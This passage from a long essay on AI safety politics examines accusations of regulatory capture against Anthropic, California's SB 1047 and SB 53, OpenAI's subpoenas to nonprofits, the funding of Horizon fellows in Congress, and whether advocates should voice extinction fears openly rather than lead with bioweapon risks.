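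Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic published a fuller reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a California bill Anthropic had supported, exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

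The exemption is good evidence against the charge. The argument about customers is weaker, because the startups that buy Anthropic's models are mostly not the ones trying to build competing models. Amodei's statement differed sharply in tone from Clark's essay. Amodei did not mention extinction, and he stressed a $200 million defense agreement, praise for President Trump's AI Action Plan and the need to keep American chips out of China. Readers who compared the two documents could reasonably wonder which one described the company's main concern.

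Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and helped their smaller competitors. Sacks replied that any regulatory agency would become "a DMV for AI", with long queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn accepted that big restaurant chains find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The restaurant example shows that a market can stay competitive under rules that somewhat favor large firms, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where the computing power needed to train a model already keeps most people out.

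### What the bills required and which companies supported them

California's AI safety bills were less strict on small firms than on large ones, and the leading AI companies did not all support them. Neither fact is what we would expect if those companies were using safety rules to shut out rivals.

The state's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. A firm that could spend that much on one model could probably afford the $4 million cost in the example above. Anthropic helped shape the amendments, but its support was still lukewarm. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that "we are not certain of this", as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. Newsom vetoed the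 bill.

Its successor, SB 53, was less demanding. It would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it in September 2025. By then, the suspicion of capture was affecting what the company wanted in a bill. KQED reported that Amodei praised SB 53 for treating large and small firms differently, saying, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

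Much of the industry opposed SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. OpenAI's position is disputed. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to warn against rules that might drive startups out of California, but he did not name SB 53, according to AI News. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that the company "did not oppose" the bill. At the least, OpenAI was not campaigning for it, and its argument about startups resembled the one Sacks would soon use against Anthropic.

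This is strong evidence against the simple version of the charge, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one, that a company might support safety rules to raise its rivals' costs. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, so the extra cost would fall mainly on large competitors who did less. The company also warned that, without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety. This position is consistent with an honest wish for rivals to spend money on safety too, but also with a wish only to raise their costs.

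Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the $7 billion annual revenue rate that Amodei reported in October 2025, Anthropic took in $1 million in a little over an hour. So SB 53 was a poor way to shut out competitors, but Levine's talk of "unique hurdles" for rich companies would also exaggerate the burden on them.

In Congress, the main 2026 proposal also put its duties on the largest firms. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice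 a year. The draft would not directly cover most businesses that only deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A leading company might accept two audits a year in exchange for freedom from state laws. Lawmakers can therefore favor the leading companies by blocking other regulation, even in a bill whose duties all fall on those companies.

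### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI had meanwhile accused nonprofits that wanted to regulate it of serving hidden interests. Elon Musk, who has a rival AI company, was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit business. OpenAI suspected that he was behind other critics of the plan, and during 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI demanded the names of all donors to The Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee, and when and how much each had given. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, but pointed out that its tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the year before.

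OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder. That is a fair question, and Politico had asked much the same about Moskovitz and Anthropic. But the subpoenas went well beyond that question. OpenAI requested all documents and communications about SB 53 from Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. Another group reported a similar request about SB 1047.

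Kwon told critics that Encode had joined the case by filing a brief against the restructuring. Kwon added that the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have Musk's backing. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit, because the links to Musk looked speculative. The judge said the court was reconsidering its decision to allow this line of inquiry after seeing how far OpenAI was taking it. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

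OpenAI would have had little reason to treat one of SB 53's sponsors as an adversary if it had regarded the bill as protection from competitors. But the lawsuit gave OpenAI another motive for the subpoenas, so they don't settle what it thought of the bill. The subpoenas did burden groups that had been open about their aims. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project afterward, and that at least one refused because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

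### Critics who want stricter rules

Sacks and Andreessen object that safety advocates would regulate too much. Other critics think the movement has become too soft on AI companies because it is close to them. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. Williams (2026), one of those worried about AI, argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

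These critics gained a concrete example on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Obernolte and Trahan. He thought the draft would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and could prevent stronger laws later. It looked to him as though Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

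The leaked bill is better evidence of commercial self-interest than anything in SB 53, but it doesn't support Sacks's theory. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking strict rules that would crush startups, while Hashim accused it of seeking weak rules that would spare Anthropic itself. The company might have had political reasons for a modest bill, since a strict one may have had no chance of passing. But people who shared its stated fears saw the text and concluded that money was the better explanation.

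### When someone can be both sincere and self-interested

Critics who accuse a bill's supporters of fanaticism attribute a different motive to them than critics who accuse them of regulatory capture. A fanatic would want a rule that prevented extinction even if it bankrupted Anthropic, whereas someone using regulation to protect the company's profits would drop the rule as soon as it threatened them. The two would disagree about a long ban on training more powerful models, but support for a reporting bill with small penalties is little evidence of either motive.

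In a coalition like the one Yandle described, a foundation officer may fund research out of fear, and a company lobbyist may use that research to win a clause that favors the company. The officer's sincerity makes the lobbyist more persuasive. In such a case, the charge of fear and the charge of self-interest are both true.

Both can also be true of the same person. Anthropic's stated strategy, as Hashim describes it, has long been that a company at the frontier of AI can take part in policy discussions in Washington and argue there for adequate safety policy. An executive who believes this has a sincere reason to want the company to win, and will also grow rich if it does. She may not know which reason moved her when she asked for a weaker clause. Telling a senator that she fears extinction would answer the charge that she was hiding an ideology, but he would still need to know what shares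 she owns to judge her financial interest.

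## The defense that moderated framing was sincere and ordinary politics

Defenders of the fellows and their funder reply that this was sincere advice of a kind common in Washington. They argue that the advisers had several real worries and chose to talk about one of them, and that Open Philanthropy published its grants and its reasons for making them. They add that political allies often want the same law for different reasons, and that the fellows supplied knowledge Congress lacked while working for people who could overrule them.

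### People with more than one worry

An adviser who fears losing control of AI can also fear a man-made pandemic, and be sincere when she talks about it. She may also think extinction is possible but unlikely. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger said the foundation took up AI safety because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". He added that many of his staff come from outside effective altruism, such as a vaccine developer who wants to make better vaccines and so already has a reason to care about pathogens.

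Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official who sat on Anthropic's board, is more alarmed. He gave his personal view in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Reasoning on his own, he has thought since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything close to current conditions, it will probably kill or severely disempower everyone. When he allows for what other thoughtful people believe, he becomes more agnostic, and he hasn't consistently thought this outcome more likely than not. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who says flatly that superintelligence would kill everyone and who suspects that people make milder statements because they worry about what they can say in polite company. Muehlhauser said the two of them differ mainly over how confident anyone can be about technology that nobody understands well yet. If he is right about himself,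 he uses milder wording because he is less certain than Yudkowsky.

This defense is a good answer to the accusation that advisers didn't mean what they said about bioweapons, though whether they were right depends on how much AI models help an attacker. It doesn't adequately answer the complaint that they left things out, because a senator who had heard only about pathogens would probably be surprised by Muehlhauser's view, even in its agnostic form.

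The fellows may not share that view. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that many of its AI policy grantees "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagree about them. The August 2022 document that embarrassed the program is more ambiguous than its critics suggest. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect "any particular worldview or affiliation".

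Both halves of that document could be sincere. A public health program can look for applicants interested in vaccines without asking what they think of vaccine mandates. But most people interested in vaccines also favor them, so the program would get a lopsided class without rejecting anyone for their opinions. Where a program advertises has a similar effect. Effective altruism's opportunities board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", and the people who browse that board are more worried about catastrophe than most. Zwetsloot's statement about screening can therefore be true even if the fellows as a group lean toward the funder's concerns, but a senator can't learn anything from it about the particular fellow in his office.

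### What Open Philanthropy published

Defenders also argue that a foundation with a secret plan would not have put so much of it online. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applicants described the fellows' duties in Congress alongside the foundation's long-term priorities. This is strong evidence that the foundation wasn't trying to hide the program.

Publishing something is different from telling the person it affects. A doctor whose fees from a drug company appear in a public database still hasn't told the patient she prescribes the drug to. David Skaggs, the former congressman who raised ethical objections to the program, asked Politico's readers to imagine that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, was paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation. Most members of Congress would want the expert to tell them about that, and would not be satisfied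 that AIPAC had listed the grant on its website.

The public record also had gaps. In October 2023, Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant, saying the number was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. The following month, The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two other Horizon supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to the fundraising website fundsforNGOs.

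Later tax filings are harder to interpret. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from those filings, shows that the two largest listed gifts to Horizon in 2024 were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to the charity and recommends where it should go, and the charity then makes the gift in its own name. The filing lists the larger gift's purpose as "HEALTH". A Senate aide who looked up these records could not have learned who had provided almost $11 million, though donors use these funds for many innocent reasons and Horizon may well tell anyone who asks where the money came from.

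### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Defenders say the senator may not need to know his adviser's deeper reasons. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements," in which people agree on an outcome and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on the principle behind it. For example, three people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one because we have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine.

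Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members would have disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had data linking small changes in sentences to the number of crimes. So the commission gave up on finding a theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

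Sunstein thought these agreements had advantages besides speed. When a court decides a case on narrow grounds, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court hasn't rejected their deepest beliefs. Friends who differ over abortion or the Middle East sometimes agree, out of respect, not to discuss the subject. A senator who finds talk of extinction absurd could likewise back a bill on reporting dangerous capabilities without conceding anything about extinction, and his adviser wouldn't have to persuade him otherwise.

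Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted scholars worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with scholars worried about more advanced AI. They suggested that the two groups set a disagreement aside when they can't expect to resolve it soon and a practical problem is urgent. For example, people could support the same norms for considering misuse before publishing research, some because they fear criminals and disinformation, and others because they fear where open development of AI will eventually lead. Stix and Maas pointed to the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists continued to agree broadly on concrete goals, which helped lead to the arms control treaty of 1972.

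Chip export controls, which national security conservatives also wanted, are a closer example. Muehlhauser counts them as progress on worst-case AI risks and credits it mostly to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years. Cross-party alliances on AI have continued. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to act on AI before "true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). A week later, Forlini wrote that some people feared the attacks on effective altruism could undo the common ground that was forming.

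Sunstein's argument defends judges who leave their deeper reasons unstated better than it defends advocates who do the same. He was writing mainly about judges, who have little time, many cases and no mandate from voters to impose a philosophy. In democratic politics, he wrote, there is "no taboo" on invoking deep theories, and he noted that the women's movement and the New Deal had drawn on them. An adviser may keep her deeper reasons out of a briefing, but Sunstein doesn't suggest that she should.

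The people in these examples also knew that they disagreed. The sentencing commissioners set theory aside because they could see it would divide them. Friends can agree to avoid a subject only if both know about it. In the senator's office, the adviser may have two reasons for the bill while the senator knows only one, in which case he hasn't agreed to set the other aside.

An agreement of this kind is honest if each party could learn the others' reasons with ordinary effort and would still endorse the policy after learning them. Suppose the senator backs the reporting bill and then finds out that his adviser fears extinction. He may be annoyed with her, but he has no reason to change his vote, because he still wants companies to report models that help people make pathogens and the bill still requires it. Now suppose the bill creates a licensing agency, and he finds out that she hopes the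 agency will refuse every license for a more powerful model. That could give him a reason to change his vote, because he thought he was voting for inspections rather than a ban.

### When a shared policy comes apart

Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can be "brittle", because people who skip the underlying argument may not know at what point they will stop agreeing. They called such an agreement a "stopgap", useful until the parties have time for the argument they postponed.

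Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. After two years, every model above the threshold has passed its bioweapons tests. A senator who cared only about bioweapons might reasonably want to raise the threshold and spare companies the expense. His adviser might want to lower it, because she worries about what more capable models will do on their own, and developers have learned to build them with less computing power. If the models keep improving, she may want their development to stop, even though they have passed every test the senator cared about. Their different motives, which didn't matter when they wrote the law, now lead them to opposite amendments.

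If the adviser foresaw this while she was drafting the bill, she withheld information about where the policy was likely to go, as well as her private feelings. The senator would have wanted that information. He might still have supported the bill, but perhaps with an expiry date or a threshold that only Congress could change.

Stix and Maas recommended tying agreements to specific measures. Two groups that endorse a named set of tests know what they have agreed to, but if they endorse only "responsible AI development", they may have agreed on nothing. A specific bill also protects the senator from motives he hasn't heard about, because it limits what anyone can do with his vote. If the bill lets an agency set the thresholds, he is much less protected and has more reason to ask what his adviser hopes the agency will do.

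### Expertise and supervision

It is easy to argue that Congress needed help with AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors, reports that less than 1% of people who earn AI doctorates go into government. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the letter attacking RAND, saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Congressional offices were competing for technical fellows before Horizon existed. According to Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, each fellow in the older TechCongress program received seven offers in 2020, and 100 offices were interested in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019.

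Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. He said government needs its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said Heinrich decides his own policies and his fellow always works under senior aides. Some other placements sound less important than the accusers implied. Senator Todd Young's fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which included several provisions on AI research.

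Supervision works well when the supervisor can judge the work. A chief of staff can tell whether a memo is clear and suits the senator's politics, but if nobody else in the office understands AI, she probably can't tell whether it leaves out the best argument against its recommendation. The lack of expertise that leads an office to take on a fellow also makes the fellow's work harder to check. The office can consult a second expert with different funding, or ask what the fellow believes and take that into account. Asking the fellow is easier, but it depends on someone thinking to ask or the fellow volunteering the information.

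### How to tell emphasis from concealment

Under all four arguments, an adviser may lead with pathogens. She may also keep quiet about extinction if she believes the argument she is making, would support the bill on that ground alone, and expects that the senator would still back the bill and trust her advice on it if he knew about her concern with extinction. If she expects him to reconsider, she should tell him before he asks. Dodging his questions would be concealment in either case, however good the bill is.

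The weakness of this test is that she has to predict his reaction and has an interest in predicting that he won't mind. When she isn't sure, she should tell him, which takes a sentence or two. An outsider can't observe what she expected but can check whether she answered questions truthfully, whether the office knew who funded her fellowship, and whether she later pushed for measures that her original argument didn't support.

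By this test, the RAND researcher's private licensing proposal was mostly legitimate with respect to its readers in Congress. He wrote that he wanted to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, so his plan did not look like only an inspection scheme, and five months later he testified about existential risk at an open Senate hearing. RAND's spokesman told Politico that the researcher had asked recipients to keep the document offline because it wasn't final, which is plausible for a draft. The public had less access than the roughly 40 congressional staffers who, by his account, had received it. Those staffers should also have known that Open Philanthropy was funding RAND's work on AI risk, but his email doesn't show whether they did.

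The fellowship's early recruitment is harder to defend, because the organizers were more open with the movement than with congressional offices about whom they wanted to recruit. Some offices would surely have asked more questions if they had known, so the organizers left out something that mattered, even if they never meant to hide it. They could have fixed this by sending each host office the selection criteria along with the fellow's résumé.

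## The argument for stating extinction fears from the start

Even if the adviser's silence about extinction is honest, it may be a poor way to get what she wants. Some people who share her fear think she should tell the senator about it at their first meeting. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI startup Conjecture, argued this in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, explained its bluntness in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Its president, Nate Soares, urged people working in AI policy to speak up in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025).

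The case for candor includes moral accusations, such as "lying" and "cowardice," and predictions about trust and results. Its proponents predict that people will discover moderate advocates are hiding their fears, and that listeners will doubt a hedged message. They expect lawmakers to choose weak remedies if nobody describes the danger to them. They also expect each moderate speaker to make the candid ones look more extreme.

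Beyond candor about the danger, Leahy and Alfour want anyone who thinks AI progress would stop "in a saner world" to say so publicly. One commenter who would happily press a button to stop progress for 50 years still thought this was asking too much. The commenter wrote that climate scientists helped their cause by saying that warming was a real risk, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt it. The adviser can likewise tell the senator that she fears extinction without asking him to ban anything. Soares would let her do this politely, by giving her view, saying that the senator needn't agree, and offering to work with him wherever their interests overlap.

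### How the senator might find out

An advocate who has spent years in this movement has usually written about it online, where a reporter can find it. She may also have to reveal her fear of extinction herself. Suppose Congress passes her bioweapons bill, and she then wants to extend it to the training of models that could escape human control. According to the forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, lawmakers would have to keep listening to her after the bill had passed, accept that AI poses larger dangers than bioterrorism, and want to help her despite their surprise that she had been worried about those dangers all along. Soares expects them to be exasperated, and thinks an advocate who talks only about bioweapons this year uses up credibility that she will need next year.

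A senator might also ask an adviser directly about her views. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, RAND's president, what risk artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) posed, and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and recommended audits and controls on where large amounts of computing power go. In the discussion of Leahy and Alfour's post, one commenter thought this understated what Matheny believed. Another was somewhat disappointed by the answer but thought calling it a lie was a stretch. Neither produced evidence of his private view, so he may have meant what he said. But anything an adviser says at a public hearing stays on the record, and a reporter can compare it with her old blog posts.

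This argument works only if exposure is fairly common and does more damage than early candor would have. Horizon's program continued after Politico's 2023 report and was still advertising places for 2027, but senators may have trusted its fellows less afterward. If offices stopped consulting fellows after such reports but kept meeting with openly alarmed groups, that would be good evidence for candor. If hostile coverage damaged the candid groups just as much, an adviser would have gained little by speaking earlier.

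### Whether a mild request seems insincere

Soares advised the people drafting SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill decided that this advice had been dead wrong, because even the mild version had proved slightly too controversial. Soares, by contrast, thought politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction. He pointed to remarks by Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had described AI rules as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to established companies. In his view, the bill's contents gave politicians little reason to think it was about extinction, since it would "practically be fishy" for people who really believed that everyone was going to die to ask for annual reports.

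A listener can judge how frightened someone is by what she asks for. If a neighbor says the building is on fire and proposes a yearly inspection, you will probably doubt that there is a fire. The adviser who talks only about pathogens avoids this problem because she hasn't mentioned extinction, but she may have another, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think arguments that a speaker considers secondary tend to sound "off", for the same reasons that she considers them secondary. For example, she might talk at length about AI and bioweapons but show little interest in screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a senator who knew something about biosecurity would wonder why.

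ControlAI, the advocacy group whose extinction campaign Alfour started, has faced this suspicion itself. It had earlier campaigned against deepfakes. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) criticized other groups for avoiding the subject of extinction. A commenter replied that the deepfakes campaign had exaggerated the problem, and guessed that its real purpose had been to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. The commenter already knew what ControlAI cared about, so the exchange doesn't show that a senator would have suspected a hidden motive.

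A mild request can also be sincere. One of Soares's readers pointed out that people who want to end most carbon emissions also support subsidies for solar power, which is normal politics. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post gave rough personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe under different policies:

| Policy | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
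| The president orders a pause in building larger models in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator requires developers to show that their models are safe | 5% |
| Countries jointly stop all AI-related progress, including chips, for ten years or more | 3% |

The commenter warned that the numbers were not well considered. They also partly reflect the fact that a world able to agree on a ten-year halt would probably be handling AI well in other ways. Still, someone with these beliefs would ask for a regulator rather than a pause, and a listener would be wrong to take that as a lack of fear.

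But listeners may still draw the wrong conclusion, and Soares's argument depends only on that. He admitted that the fate of SB 1047 was consistent with both his view and his friend's. A better test would present the same bill to similar groups of listeners, mentioning extinction to only one group, and ask how sincere the speaker seemed. Soares's argument would fail if the explanation that left out extinction seemed at least as sincere. It would also be weaker if politicians dismissed openly extinction-focused bills as regulatory capture as often as they dismissed bills with narrower justifications.

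### Whether lawmakers can solve a problem they haven't heard about

MIRI worries that policymakers, who are used to trading concessions, could turn a bill meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. It expects them to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that AI smarter than people could kill everyone, including their own children. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI-assisted bioterrorism and superintelligence call for quite different remedies.

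On this view, the main obstacle is ignorance. Alfour wrote that most of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed hadn't heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that once they had, persuading them was the easiest step. More than 100 British lawmakers have backed the group's campaign. One reader objected that a politician may sign a vague statement after a single briefing, but needs much firmer conviction to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money. In Soares's favorite anecdote, his companions wasted their time being cautious with an elected official who already shared their fears. At a dinner in late 2024, the boldest thing they could bring themselves to say was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a much bigger worry.

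A volunteer with the protest group PauseAI now thinks extinction should be at the center of everything the group does. The volunteer used to believe, as moderate advocates might hope, that people who join for one reason will come to care about others, just as some people become vegan for the environment and later start to care about animals. But when the volunteer persuaded the organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, it got "literally zero uptake", and the volunteer wasn't sure why. A failed appeal to artists on Facebook is weak evidence about how senators would respond, but it does suggest that allies who join over one concern won't necessarily come to share others on their own.

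Defenders of moderation reply that many useful policies don't depend on the premise that AI could cause extinction. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post observed that people campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without explaining that they would prefer world peace. MIRI itself also makes a less dramatic request, that governments and companies build the means to halt AI development in case they later decide to. A senator who cares only about cyberattacks could support part of that. Muehlhauser credits behind-the-scenes work for the chip controls, the international network of AI safety institutes and companies' own safety policies. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is "far from sufficient".

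Yudkowsky and Soares answer that none of this will prevent superintelligence. The two sides disagree partly about how much policy is enough. A lawmaker who fears only bioweapons can vote for testing and reporting, which is sufficient if those measures would make AI safe. But if safety requires a worldwide halt, it is hard to see how he would vote for one without hearing about the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can reject this argument for candor without taking a position on trust.

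Candor may also lose votes. One of Soares's critics asked who would have switched sides to support a stricter SB 1047, since AI companies and venture capitalists had lobbied against even the mild version. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had thought his version less likely to pass but better for the public conversation.

Later votes by lawmakers who first heard about AI risk through bioweapons or cyberattacks could show who is right. If they support measures against loss of control about as often as colleagues who heard about extinction from the start, the moderate approach did little harm. If they vote to relax the rules as soon as models pass their bioweapons tests, MIRI's worry was justified.

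### Whether moderate speakers make candid ones look extreme

The Overton window is the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable. Leahy and Alfour tell advocates who feel stuck inside it that "YOU ARE the Overton window." Suppose ten experts privately think AI development should stop, but eight of them publicly say only that companies should run more tests. A lawmaker who listens to all ten will conclude that stopping is a fringe idea with two supporters. That makes it riskier for any of the eight to speak up.

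Leahy and Alfour say people repeatedly told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping AI development. Leahy and Alfour blamed enthusiasm for "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that promoted such policies, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which made a moratorium look like one of the extremes.

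The example of the ten experts assumes that they agree in private. Critics of the post thought Leahy and Alfour had attributed beliefs to people who didn't hold them, and the commenter who preferred a regulator to a pause is one example. If six of the eight really do favor more tests, the lawmaker's count is almost correct.

We could test the claim by checking whether, after well-known moderates speak out, candid groups get meetings more easily and journalists stop treating them as oddities. But AI has also been improving, and one of Soares's critics thought this explained almost all of the change in attitudes in Washington. Soares disagreed, saying that congressional staffers had received him well as early as the summer of 2023. It would help to compare two countries whose experts differ in how openly they speak, since both countries would see the same AI progress.

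### First impressions and guilt by association

An adviser who begins by warning about extinction may not get a second meeting. MIRI accepts that it may be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" by policymakers, but expects its reputation for straight talk to outlast those setbacks. An institute can wait for that more easily than a fellow who has only a year or two in the office.

There are psychological reasons to expect warnings of extinction to be received badly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Its argument is about the general public, and senators may be different. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder argued that campaigns should approach the public through nearer harms, partly because a British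 trial had found extinction the least motivating of the AI harms it tested. But the founder praised ControlAI for talking to legislators about extinction.

Soares's best evidence that officials can tolerate hearing about extinction comes from seeking endorsements for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive for a book with that title, though seven is a small number and people who dislike a book rarely offer a blurb. Most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private had agreed to do so publicly. Even in 2025, politicians seem to have thought that being publicly associated with the idea would hurt them.

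Stating extinction fears openly was probably riskier in 2023. Another of Soares's readers, who had worked on a report written mostly that year, described fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction". The reader wrote that pushing too hard was counterproductive then but no longer was by 2025. If that is right, Soares's good experiences in 2025 don't show that the first Horizon fellows should have opened with extinction. Evidence that offices turned away candid advisers in 2023 but welcomed them later would support this reply, and evidence that they had welcomed them all along would count against it.

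The adviser might avoid the worst reactions by choosing her words well. *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution*, another forum post, suggests stating the existential stakes in terms the listener can take in and then explaining how her proposals fit with other people's aims. Its author admits to very limited experience of such conversations in Washington.

Moderates also fear that candid advocates will discredit them. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post, who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants, reported that they called this "poisoning the well". For example, enthusiastic newcomers meet a Senate staffer and show that they don't understand Congress. The staffer is polite to them but laughs about it afterward. When an established think tank proposes something similar six months later, the staffer already associates the idea with fools. The commenter believed this happens,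 but suspected that fear of it pushes everyone into saying the same cautious things.

Candor can quickly attract unwelcome allies, as it did in the discussion under Soares's essay. Soares had asked people to describe the danger plainly. One commenter wanted them to call AI developers evil as well, and others were soon discussing Adolf Eichmann. An AI safety researcher at OpenAI objected to the Nazi comparisons and said that radicals often hurt the causes they support. Soares said it was a tangent to ask whether particular people are evil, but by then the question had taken over much of the thread.

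Violence could do far more damage. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reported that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. A senator who remembered the attack might be wary of anyone who told him that AI could end humanity. An adviser who kept quiet about sharing that fear would be protected only until the senator found out. Moderate groups with known ties to the movement had good reason to keep their distance from openly alarmed groups if they lost fewer meetings after the attack than those groups did. If they lost just as many, their moderation didn't protect them.

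## Whether bioweapon warnings were a pretext: the evidence on AI assistance

Scientists can test the warning that AI may soon help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen, and they have been doing so since 2023. Critics who call the warning a pretext usually point to the poor quality of the early studies. The studies' flaws don't show that the people who relied on them were insincere or wrong.

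### What an uplift study needs

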